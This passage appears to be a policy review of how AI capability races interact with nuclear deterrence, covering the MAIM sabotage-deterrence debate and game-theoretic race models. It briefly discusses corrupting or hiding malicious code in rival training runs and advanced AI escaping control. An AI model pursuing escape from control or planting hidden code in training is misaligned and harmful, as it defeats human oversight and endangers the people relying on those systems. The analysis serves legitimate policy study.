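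### How a large lead could break deterrence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed case against Fearon's conclusion. Pimpale argues that the high cost of missile defense has protected the second strike more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the cost advantage.

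Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. The leading state could then afford large satellite networks to search for submarines and missile trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might cut the expected deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the moral taboo against striking first. The lagging state could add silos and submarines, but each might cost more to build than the leader would pay to neutralise it.

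*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what would follow if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. It adopts this assumption, without trying to prove it, from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, along with their assumption that states are rational and put survival first. To give its owner a decisive military advantage, the system would have to produce a very sudden leap in military power and remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear-armed rival that believed the system could do both would see the project as a threat to its existence.

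The rival might then attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It would not have to think it could win a full nuclear war, only that a limited attack would probably stay limited and was less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman find three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States has no race to win.
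- It keeps the project secret, which is unlikely given the energy, buildings, chips and people involved.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Espionage makes the problem harder to avoid, because the United States may lose its lead if rivals can steal the technology, and rivals have more reason to use force if they cannot.

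This argument is compatible with Fearon's, because Katzke and Futerman describe what happens if AI can break deterrence, and Fearon doubts that it can. Goldstein and Salib consider both possibilities in a Lawfare article, arguing that the winner of the race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and that everyone is in danger regardless of who wins if it fails. The belief that superintelligence would break deterrence therefore makes it look worth racing for and also gives a rival a reason to attack.

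Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is more worried about speed. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its deterrent might feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, contact between the two militaries and work on ideas such as mutually assured destruction. Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, leaving no time to repeat that process.

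### Information, testing and factories

The two sides mostly disagree about how far intelligence can make up for missing information, a lack of testing and limited industrial capacity. Pimpale's own cost figures suggest that limited industrial capacity is a serious obstacle. At two American launch companies, research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending, sales and administration took 21 to 22 percent, and making and launching the products took the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI made all the research, development, sales and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor at a third of its original price would still cost more than three times as much as the missile.

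Pimpale replies that parts are expensive for the same reasons as finished products. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. Paperwork and security clearances add to the cost of military products. Large savings are therefore possible, but every supplier would have to cut its costs, and the holder would still need years to build what it had designed.

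Rivals would see that construction and could respond to it. Winter-Levy describes a less visible danger, that AI could extract more from the intelligence the United States already collects. Analysts probably cannot keep up with the existing satellite images and intercepted signals. Better software might sharply reduce the area where a missile truck could be hiding, and Russia or China might not know anything had changed. If AI progress turned into military advantage faster than they could adapt, they would be vulnerable for a time.

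Limits on testing would still hold the attacker back. Its navy could check part of its tracking system by following submarines in peacetime, but the attacker could not practise destroying every submarine, missile truck and silo at once. It also could not safely test malicious software on a rival's nuclear command system, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack.

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Results like this make it unwise to assume that a technical problem will remain unsolved because human experts have failed to solve it. But a plan for a first strike, unlike a mathematical proof, depends on secret facts about an enemy and can't be checked by a computer before anyone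 relies on it.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, published in October by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how much work certain problems require. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. The result is relevant to Geist's argument about computing because it shows that limits specialists took for granted can turn out to be wrong. But the improvement was tiny (the exponent for one problem fell from 2 to 1.9992), and these problems were already far easier than the ones Geist has in mind.

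The work on cryptography is closer to the systems that carry launch orders. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. Two years of expert review had missed the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK was not yet in use, but in December The Record reported on unpublished discoveries about cryptography that is in use. American officials urged a faster switch to newer methods but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

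These discoveries make it riskier to rely on encryption alone. They do not undermine the printed codes that Fearon suggests, because no amount of computing can break a message encrypted with a secret, truly random key that is used only once. Breaking a code would reveal a submarine's position only if the messages contained it, and would not destroy a bunker.

The evidence so far supports Fearon's view as long as threatened states have time to respond. His case is weaker for a sudden jump in ability, especially one that rivals cannot see. Winter-Levy expects some obstacles to remain even then, because governments would need time to test a new capability, decide whether to trust it and change their plans.

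### What leaders would believe

Rendall and colleagues point out that rivals act on what they believe, so even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis. A state would be more likely to take that risk if it could see the rival's AI improving at explosive speed.

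Such fears would probably change a state's nuclear forces before they led to an attack. Pimpale expects worried states to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that these states would also have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts a 1983 incident in which a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors. An officer whose government expected an AI-assisted first strike might have been less willing to assume that the alarm was false.

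Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other will attack first. Russia responded to American missile defence by developing new weapons rather than attacking, which fits this expectation. China's smaller arsenal might give its leaders less confidence that enough weapons would survive an attack, but they too could start by building more and hiding them better.

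The holder could also misjudge its own system. New technologies often look more effective at first than they are, so a government might overestimate its ability to disarm a rival and make demands it would otherwise consider too dangerous.

Frightened leaders may still hold back because, as Winter-Levy notes, they know what a nuclear war would look like and are much less sure how bad life under a rival's superhuman AI would be. Statements from the leading country can make that prospect seem worse. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They think such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

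## Theory: deterrence by threat of sabotage, and its critics

If rivals are frightened enough to attack an AI project, its builder might hold back to avoid an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turned this idea into a strategy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. They predict what states will do and recommend a way to make the result less dangerous.

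### The prediction and the recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that major powers will try to stop any rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence. Other states would see a threat to their survival whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it, so they would disable the project before it was finished by secretly corrupting its training, launching cyberattacks or damaging its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this situation, because advanced AI depends on large, expensive facilities that are easier to damage than to protect. If the AI is reliably controllable, other states would fear only that the rival would use it to dominate them.

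In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without people. They distinguish this from research in which AI only assists. They expect a recursion to make small leads compound, and say that leading companies are planning for one.

Left to itself, the urge to sabotage could lead to surprise attacks and uncontrolled escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that states:

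- agree on or at least announce an escalation ladder, running from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to attacks on targets unrelated to AI, so that a rival can see what comes next and back down
- build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill few people
- let rivals see enough, through inspections if necessary, to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers
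- avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a bid for dominance

Under the last recommendation, a country would deliberately leave some of its most valuable property exposed. The reasoning is that a rival that knows it could stop a project later has less reason to attack now.

### Why it is not nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off that rests on each side's second-strike capability. Under MAD, a state uses its weapons after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before the rival has used its AI against anyone. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, because MAIM requires both sides to keep that ability.

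Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD and compare it instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. They complain that critics keep testing MAIM against MAD's assumptions. Wildeford and Delaney do this most systematically in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, using seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence effective.

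| Nuclear deterrence | The equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger | Progress is gradual, and no single step clearly calls for a response |
| The victim can see missiles coming | A builder might hide its project, and outsiders might misjudge one they can see |
| The victim knows who fired | An attacker can disguise its work as someone else's |
| Retaliatory forces survive the first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack |
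| Retaliation is almost certain to get through | Sabotage may fail |
| Weapons do nothing until someone fires them | Advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer on attribution and on surviving a first strike. A state that plans to retaliate must know who attacked it and still have the means to strike back, but a builder that expects sabotage can be deterred without knowing who would carry it out. Disguise may even make the threat more believable, since a saboteur that expects to escape blame has less to fear. But a state that intends to act early still has to recognise the danger and have a way to stop it, so most of the table remains relevant.

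### Three premises and two conclusions

Oscar Delaney, who wrote that critique with Peter Wildeford, later reorganised the debate in his article for IAPS. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the rival, though he notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia might have more reason than China to use sabotage because it cannot compete in AI. His version has three premises:

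1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months.
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Together they lead to what Delaney calls descriptive MAIM, the conclusion that the United States will not develop superintelligence unilaterally. Normative MAIM is the separate conclusion that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that people should try to bring this about. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of the original paper conceded that it could have distinguished the two more clearly.

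Delaney puts the first premise at about 70 percent and the other two at about 60 percent each, which gives descriptive MAIM a chance of about 25 percent. His figures also imply a 30 percent chance that China does not expect to be disempowered, and a 28 percent chance that it does but fails to cause a six-month delay. In the remaining 17 percent, China sabotages American AI effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which is the most likely route to a major war. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that MAIM could fail because sabotage never happens or because it happens and fails to deter.

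The premises also affect one another. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to escalate, they would be less likely to attack. If American leaders expected China to attack and their own government to give in, they might decide not to race, or not to race openly.

### A threshold that nobody can see

A rival has to recognise a bid for dominance before it can stop one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, doubts that the United States and China could reliably recognise one. Arnold thinks they would pay too much attention to chips, computing power and data centres, when new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed with much less money and infrastructure than American companies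 were using. Senior American officials said they were surprised.

Rapid progress makes AI projects harder to monitor, because a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before foreign intelligence services understood what had happened. There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many with several sites. Spying can itself raise tensions, since the access that lets a state monitor a project may also let it steal the results. Each side would have reasons to hide its progress and spread false information about it.

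A state could make two kinds of error. It might miss a rival's real bid for superintelligence and find out only after the rival had succeeded. Or it might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, conclude that the rival was pulling ahead in AI, and attack.

The second error, a false alarm, could be common. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of making a real bid in a given year. Suppose also that an intelligence service would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. The chance of a correct alarm would be 4.5 percent and the chance of a false one 9.5 percent, so about two in three alarms would be false. If the chance of a real bid were 50 percent, nine in ten alarms would be correct. Alarms would therefore be more reliable late in a race, when a real bid is more likely but there might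 be little time left to act.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion by checking MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three of them concern the red line, the point at which a threatened response begins:

- A state cannot get what it wants without crossing the line.
- Others can tell when it has crossed.
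- They can explain to it beforehand where the line is.

Deterrence also requires the capability and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the expected gain, and the target must take both into account.

Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's main weakness. A recursion is about as late as anyone could intervene, and the step from permitted AI programming to a decisive advantage might be short. A builder could also approach a recursion gradually, with each new model doing a little more of the research than the last, so that no single step justified an attack. Drawing the line earlier would not solve the problem, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming also becomes more useful for AI research. Even developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training.

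He also finds a circularity. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections. But without inspections, a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on its own is a clear enough line. Most projections, they say, allow months or years between the start of this process and superintelligence, which is enough time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. Governments could clarify their positions in continuing talks, and if talks failed, minor sabotage would warn the builder that it had gone too far.

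This reply deals with only half of the problem, because a vague threat can make a builder cautious but does not help the other side find out what the builder is doing. Everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid, but a recursion would take place inside a data centre that might look unchanged from outside. The observability problem therefore weakens Delaney's first two premises, because China may not realise that it is about to be disempowered, or may realise too late to act.

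### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Even a state that recognised the danger might be unable to remove it. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded to the MAIM paper within the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). One of their main objections was that it would be difficult to hit hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild, move its training elsewhere, spread the work over many sites or put data centres underground.

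Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are hard to bury because they are so large and give off so much heat. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres, laboratories and chip supply would take time and money away from AI development. A builder that hardened its facilities anyway and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions and give others a stronger case for acting against it.

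Proponents of deterrence by sabotage are right that the facilities are exposed. Iran's strikes on data centres, in a conflict that had little to do with AI, show that a state can hit some of them. Stopping an entire national effort is much harder, and the targeted state would still know how to resume it.

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay progress without preventing it. Developers could restore a corrupted training run from a copy saved before the damage. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied than those centrifuges and has many owners, who could switch off the power once they noticed an attack. In two tabletop exercises he describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but did not stop it. He notes that the sample is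 small.

Rapid growth also favours the defender. Suppose a country's total computing power is doubling every year when an attack destroys 90 percent of it but leaves the supply of new chips intact. If deliveries continued as planned, they would restore the original level in about 11 months. The country would reach twice that level about six months later than it would have without the attack, and four times that level less than four months later.

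The leading project might lose no computing power. Suppose it had a quarter of the country's computing power, and an attack destroyed 70 percent of the total. If the government gave the project nine tenths of what survived, the project would have 27 percent of the original total, slightly more than before. The country's other users of AI would lose nearly all of their computing power, but a government that thought it was fighting for national survival might accept that. An attack on chip factories would cause a longer delay. But the most important factories for American AI are in Taiwan, so attacking them could start a much larger war.

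The second and third premises are weaker if sabotage only delays a project. A delay of a few months would not meet Delaney's definition of effective sabotage, and the United States might prefer to wait out a longer one rather than back down. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM might not prevent superintelligence, but argue that it would still be useful if it slowed a bid for dominance, made the builder spend money on defence or steered the builder towards less risky methods. They hope it would give states some years to set up a system of verification.

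Delaney mentions that an attacker could do more harm by hiding malicious code in an American training run, or simply claiming to have done so, than by destroying machines. The United States might then be afraid to use the finished AI for military purposes. This would make a controllable system less valuable by casting doubt on whether its holder controlled it, and new hardware would not remove the doubt.

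### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A rival might be able to sabotage a project but be afraid to do so. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Firing missiles at a data centre would also violate current norms, which treat training an AI as ordinary business. The United States might assume that China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

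Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand what is at stake. They say MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, so the early steps on the ladder would not require a new policy. They also regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. A government might find that argument useful at home, but the victim would be unlikely to accept it, and international law usually forbids preventive attacks.

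Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a subtler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A builder loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers a successful attack, so it has little reason to give in.

A short calculation shows when this objection holds. Let G be the builder's gain if its project succeeds, p the probability that sabotage stops it, and d any further damage that a successful attack would do. If giving up the project is worth nothing to the builder, it will stop only when

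(1 − p)G < pd, which means p > G / (G + d)

If the prize is worth ten times the extra damage, sabotage would need a better than 91 percent chance of success to deter the builder, but 50 percent would be enough if the damage were as large as the prize. So a state that cannot count on its sabotage would have to threaten something much worse than the loss of the project. Abecassis predicts this shift from denial, which makes an action fail, to punishment, which harms whoever takes the action even if it succeeds. He considers punishment more dangerous because the attacks would spread to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

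The same calculation shows that a bargain could make deterrence easier, because giving up the project is worth more to the builder if its rival gives up too. If the prize is worth 10, the extra damage 1 and a mutual slowdown 4, sabotage needs only about a 55 percent chance of success to deter the builder. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI, which supports his third premise. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise describe deterrence as a path to cooperation, because few states would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating.

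The threat of sabotage may work only for a limited time, though. Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block an attack. A developer that expected this would have a reason to hurry through the period when it was vulnerable, or to hide its progress.

### Whether the threat would make war more likely

Normative MAIM could be wrong even if all three premises were right. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes a spiral, like the one Fearon fears in a nuclear crisis, in which each government moves to attack first because it expects the other to.

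Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, because sudden breakthroughs and poor visibility into rivals' programmes would push states towards early attacks. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Escalation ladders, talks and inspections would at least give states a chance to stop before that point.

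Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendation relies heavily on their prediction that attacks would be likely anyway. If they would be, organising them into small, predictable steps should save lives. But Burdette and Demelash judged preventive war unlikely overall, and if they are right, teaching governments to expect and prepare for sabotage could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM escalates into a nuclear war, it leads to a joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. People will rank the risks differently depending on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how much they value a future shared with China, and how hard they think it is to make AI do what its makers intend. A slowdown would give researchers more time to solve that last problem. If the AI is already controllable, much of this benefit disappears,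 and the main argument left for MAIM is that it could keep any one country from dominating the rest.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, agrees that misperception is the main danger but proposes a different response. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. The problem is worse when those states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other's capabilities and intentions, which contributed to repeated crises. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in code, data and private computer clusters.

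Kreps would shorten the ambiguous period by developing AGI faster, provided that governments and companies could follow one another's progress through published tests and signs such as computing power and energy use. She also hopes AGI would help prevent crises by simulating how a rival might interpret a threat or sanction. States could agree on common assumptions and formats for these simulations without sharing the systems that run them. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while its rival kept quiet.

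Kreps's case for openness supports the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues want, but her case for speed is weaker, because faster progress would leave even less time to notice and interpret a breakthrough. Mueller, in the same volume, also expects decisions about war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, since they involve many factors and history offers few comparable cases. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so acceleration could remove many years of suspicion. Brundage, also in that volume, predicted that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short even without acceleration.

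### Other ways to prevent an attack

Most of the alternatives would protect AI projects, which Hendrycks and colleagues would leave exposed to sabotage. In the most confrontational version, described by Wildeford and Delaney, the United States could harden its AI facilities, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. This would keep an American victory in the race possible. Wildeford and Delaney call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. It would also deepen the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

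Mueller's chapter, "Averting Attacks Against AGI Development", sorts the measures a builder could take to avert attacks into three approaches, which correspond to denial, punishment and positive incentives.

"Protect and preempt" means making an attack look unlikely to succeed by hiding, hardening, defending or duplicating facilities. It can also mean destroying the attacker's weapons first, which risks war. The builder pays most of the costs of protection in advance and may still leave a weak point somewhere. Protection also fails to deter attacks that are almost free, because a rival has little reason not to try a cheap cyberattack, even with a tiny chance of success.

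"Threaten and respond" means deterring an attack by threatening retaliation that would outweigh the attacker's gain. Nuclear and conventional forces probably already deter large strikes, but the threat is less believable against small or deniable ones. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough because, as Mueller points out, a state that was losing the race might happily sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy the leader's more advanced one. Announcing an exact red line also lets an opponent safely go right up to it.

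"Reassure and reward" means making peace more attractive than attack. A builder could share technology or open its work to outside scrutiny. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a desperate state that started a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. But reassurance takes time, because foreign governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions and trust actions more than words.

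Combining the three creates conflicts. A builder cannot both protect its data centres as well as possible and leave them vulnerable to reassure others. Sharing technology might make a rival less hostile but more able to attack. Mueller also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI vulnerable enough for MAIM, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies.

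Some measures have few such drawbacks. Spare capacity threatens no one and makes a project harder to stop, and better ways to trace attacks make deniable sabotage less tempting. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the future military power of AGI. This could be difficult for the United States, because AI companies and their supporters have strong reasons to attract investment with impressive claims.

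Abecassis would keep the threat of force but use it much earlier. He suggests red lines around advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see and attack more easily than an algorithm. States would then prevent advanced AI development altogether, which would delay some of its benefits. They would also have to make the threat before they had much evidence of danger, so it would be harder to justify to their own citizens.

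Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. They would also gather better intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make their AI systems and societies more resilient. Mazarr includes cybersecurity, disaster recovery and training for the public because he expects advanced AI to bring a series of separate dangers, such as engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure, before it gives any country complete dominance.

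Mazarr recognises that the promise not to attack would be only as strong as the trust behind it. The plan relies less on that promise than on each side's confidence that it could withstand an attack and retaliate. It suits two countries that can keep up with each other, but offers little to Russia, which is already behind. It also assumes that AI progresses gradually. Mazarr accepts that leaders might act differently if a single threshold appeared and one of them faced strategic defeat.

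Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar reasoning to American policy. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it. A country that could ride out a rival's success would have less reason to expect disempowerment, so the strategy undercuts Delaney's first premise. It would help most if both sides adopted it. If only the leading country did, its rivals might wonder whether its defences were meant to protect it from retaliation after it attacked them.

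## Game models and war games of the race

A state that expects great benefits from superhuman AI may prefer to build it first, copy it or steal it, because destroying a rival's project would not give the state an AI of its own. Game theorists have tried to work out when states would race and when they would hold back. Other researchers have run war games in which people play government and company leaders, to see what they do.

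### Why both sides speed up

The first formal model of an AI race was *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. It explored how the competitors' abilities, mutual hostility and uncertainty affect how much safety they sacrifice to win. In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon point out that this model does not explain why the competitors invest in the race, which their own model tries to explain. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and whose payoffs are very different from those of today's AI.

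Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. One country gets AGI first and receives a benefit, A. The other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

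The table gives one country's expected payoff for each pair of choices, using the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

| This country | Its rival | Expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | Holds back | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Holds back | Holds back | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

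When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised in 1950.

When c is 3, accelerating alone is worth only 5, so a country that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate. Both countries holding back and both accelerating are therefore stable outcomes, and game theorists call the problem of settling on the better one a coordination game.

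The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma whenever

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a slower rival, not counting the danger, and equals 2 in the example. The danger doesn't deter a country whose rival has already accelerated, because that country bears c whether or not it accelerates too.

### How much trust restraint requires

It follows from these payoffs that a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than

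(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

With a gain of 2 and a danger of 3, it would have to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival. If the danger were 10, it would need to be only 20 percent sure. If the danger were 1, the fraction would be greater than one, so even complete trust would not be enough. Inspections can therefore help only if both countries already think that racing is dangerous enough. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that cooperation requires a shared belief that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first, and ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

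That shared belief is less likely if the AI is controllable, because loss of control then adds little to c, and fear of whoever holds the AI widens the gap between A and B. Both changes push the two countries towards the prisoner's dilemma.

Two countries could end up racing even if one of them is reluctant. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may care more about developing the most advanced models and China more about putting them to use. Suppose the gap between winning and losing is therefore 4 for China and 8 for the United States, and c is 1.5. China would hold back if the United States did. But the United States would accelerate whatever China did, so China would accelerate too.

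Real governments can change their pace as they go. Abraham and colleagues therefore also describe a game with many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Until it arrives, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI, which are C for each if both hold back and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country chooses a pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

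[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

In the example with c at 1, the second bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, careful development has to earn only about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone, which might be realistic if rushed products fail or drive customers away. At a 50 percent chance it has to earn 1 more, and at 80 percent, 4 more. So two countries could have good reason to hold back while AGI seemed distant and lose that reason as it came closer.

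The two countries could also agree to hold back until one of them cheats, after which both accelerate for good. This threat can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and restraint leaves both countries better off in the meantime. But each country must be able to detect cheating, and a country that cheats and gets AGI in the same round is never punished. The commitment problem is the same here, because the country that gets AGI no longer needs the agreement.

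The model assumes that both countries agree about AGI's benefits and dangers, that AGI is certain to arrive and that no third country matters. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that haste might cause small accidents, leading to a public backlash that slows the country that is rushing. Accelerating would then be a worse way to win than the model assumes.

### When a rival would rather destroy than acquire

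The countries in this model cannot steal from or attack each other, but the payoffs suggest when they would want to. In the example with c at 1, a country that loses an accelerated race still ends up with a payoff of 1, because it can adopt the winner's technology. If a world without AGI is worth zero to both countries, the loser is better off than it would be in that world, so it has no reason to destroy the technology for good. But it does have a reason to steal the technology, since theft would move its payoff from B towards A.

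With c at 3, the loser ends up with −1 and would prefer that nobody had AGI. It would also prefer this if B were negative, as B would be for a government that expected the winner to overthrow it. A fast follower expects B to be close to A, while the China in Delaney's first premise expects it to be far below zero. A forecast of theft or sabotage therefore depends heavily on what Chinese leaders think would happen to them if they lost. Even a state that would gain from a rival's success might use sabotage to buy time if it thought it could then win the race.

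Root includes sabotage from the start. In the first game of the series, the economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition fiercer and less stable.

This view of repeated play is gloomier than that of Abraham and colleagues, who find that it can support cooperation. The two results are compatible because repetition helps only if the victim can punish the cheat later, and a wonder weapon could prevent that.

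In Root's final game, cooperation becomes possible because of shared dangers that accumulate over time, including the spread of the technology. The first model shows why this accumulation might matter. If c began at 1 and rose by 0.5 a year while the gain from accelerating stayed at 2, the prisoner's dilemma would end after two years. After four years, each country would hold back only if it were about two-thirds sure that the other would too. But one country could win before then, while racing was still the better choice for each.

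The cooperation Root has in mind supports nonproliferation, which means keeping others from getting dangerous AI. This part of the argument applies even to a system that obeys perfectly, because a terrorist group could make it obey too. Two countries that had such a system, or were about to, would have good reason to keep it from everyone else. A country far behind would have less reason to help, since it would be kept out too.

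### Why an agreement would be hard to check

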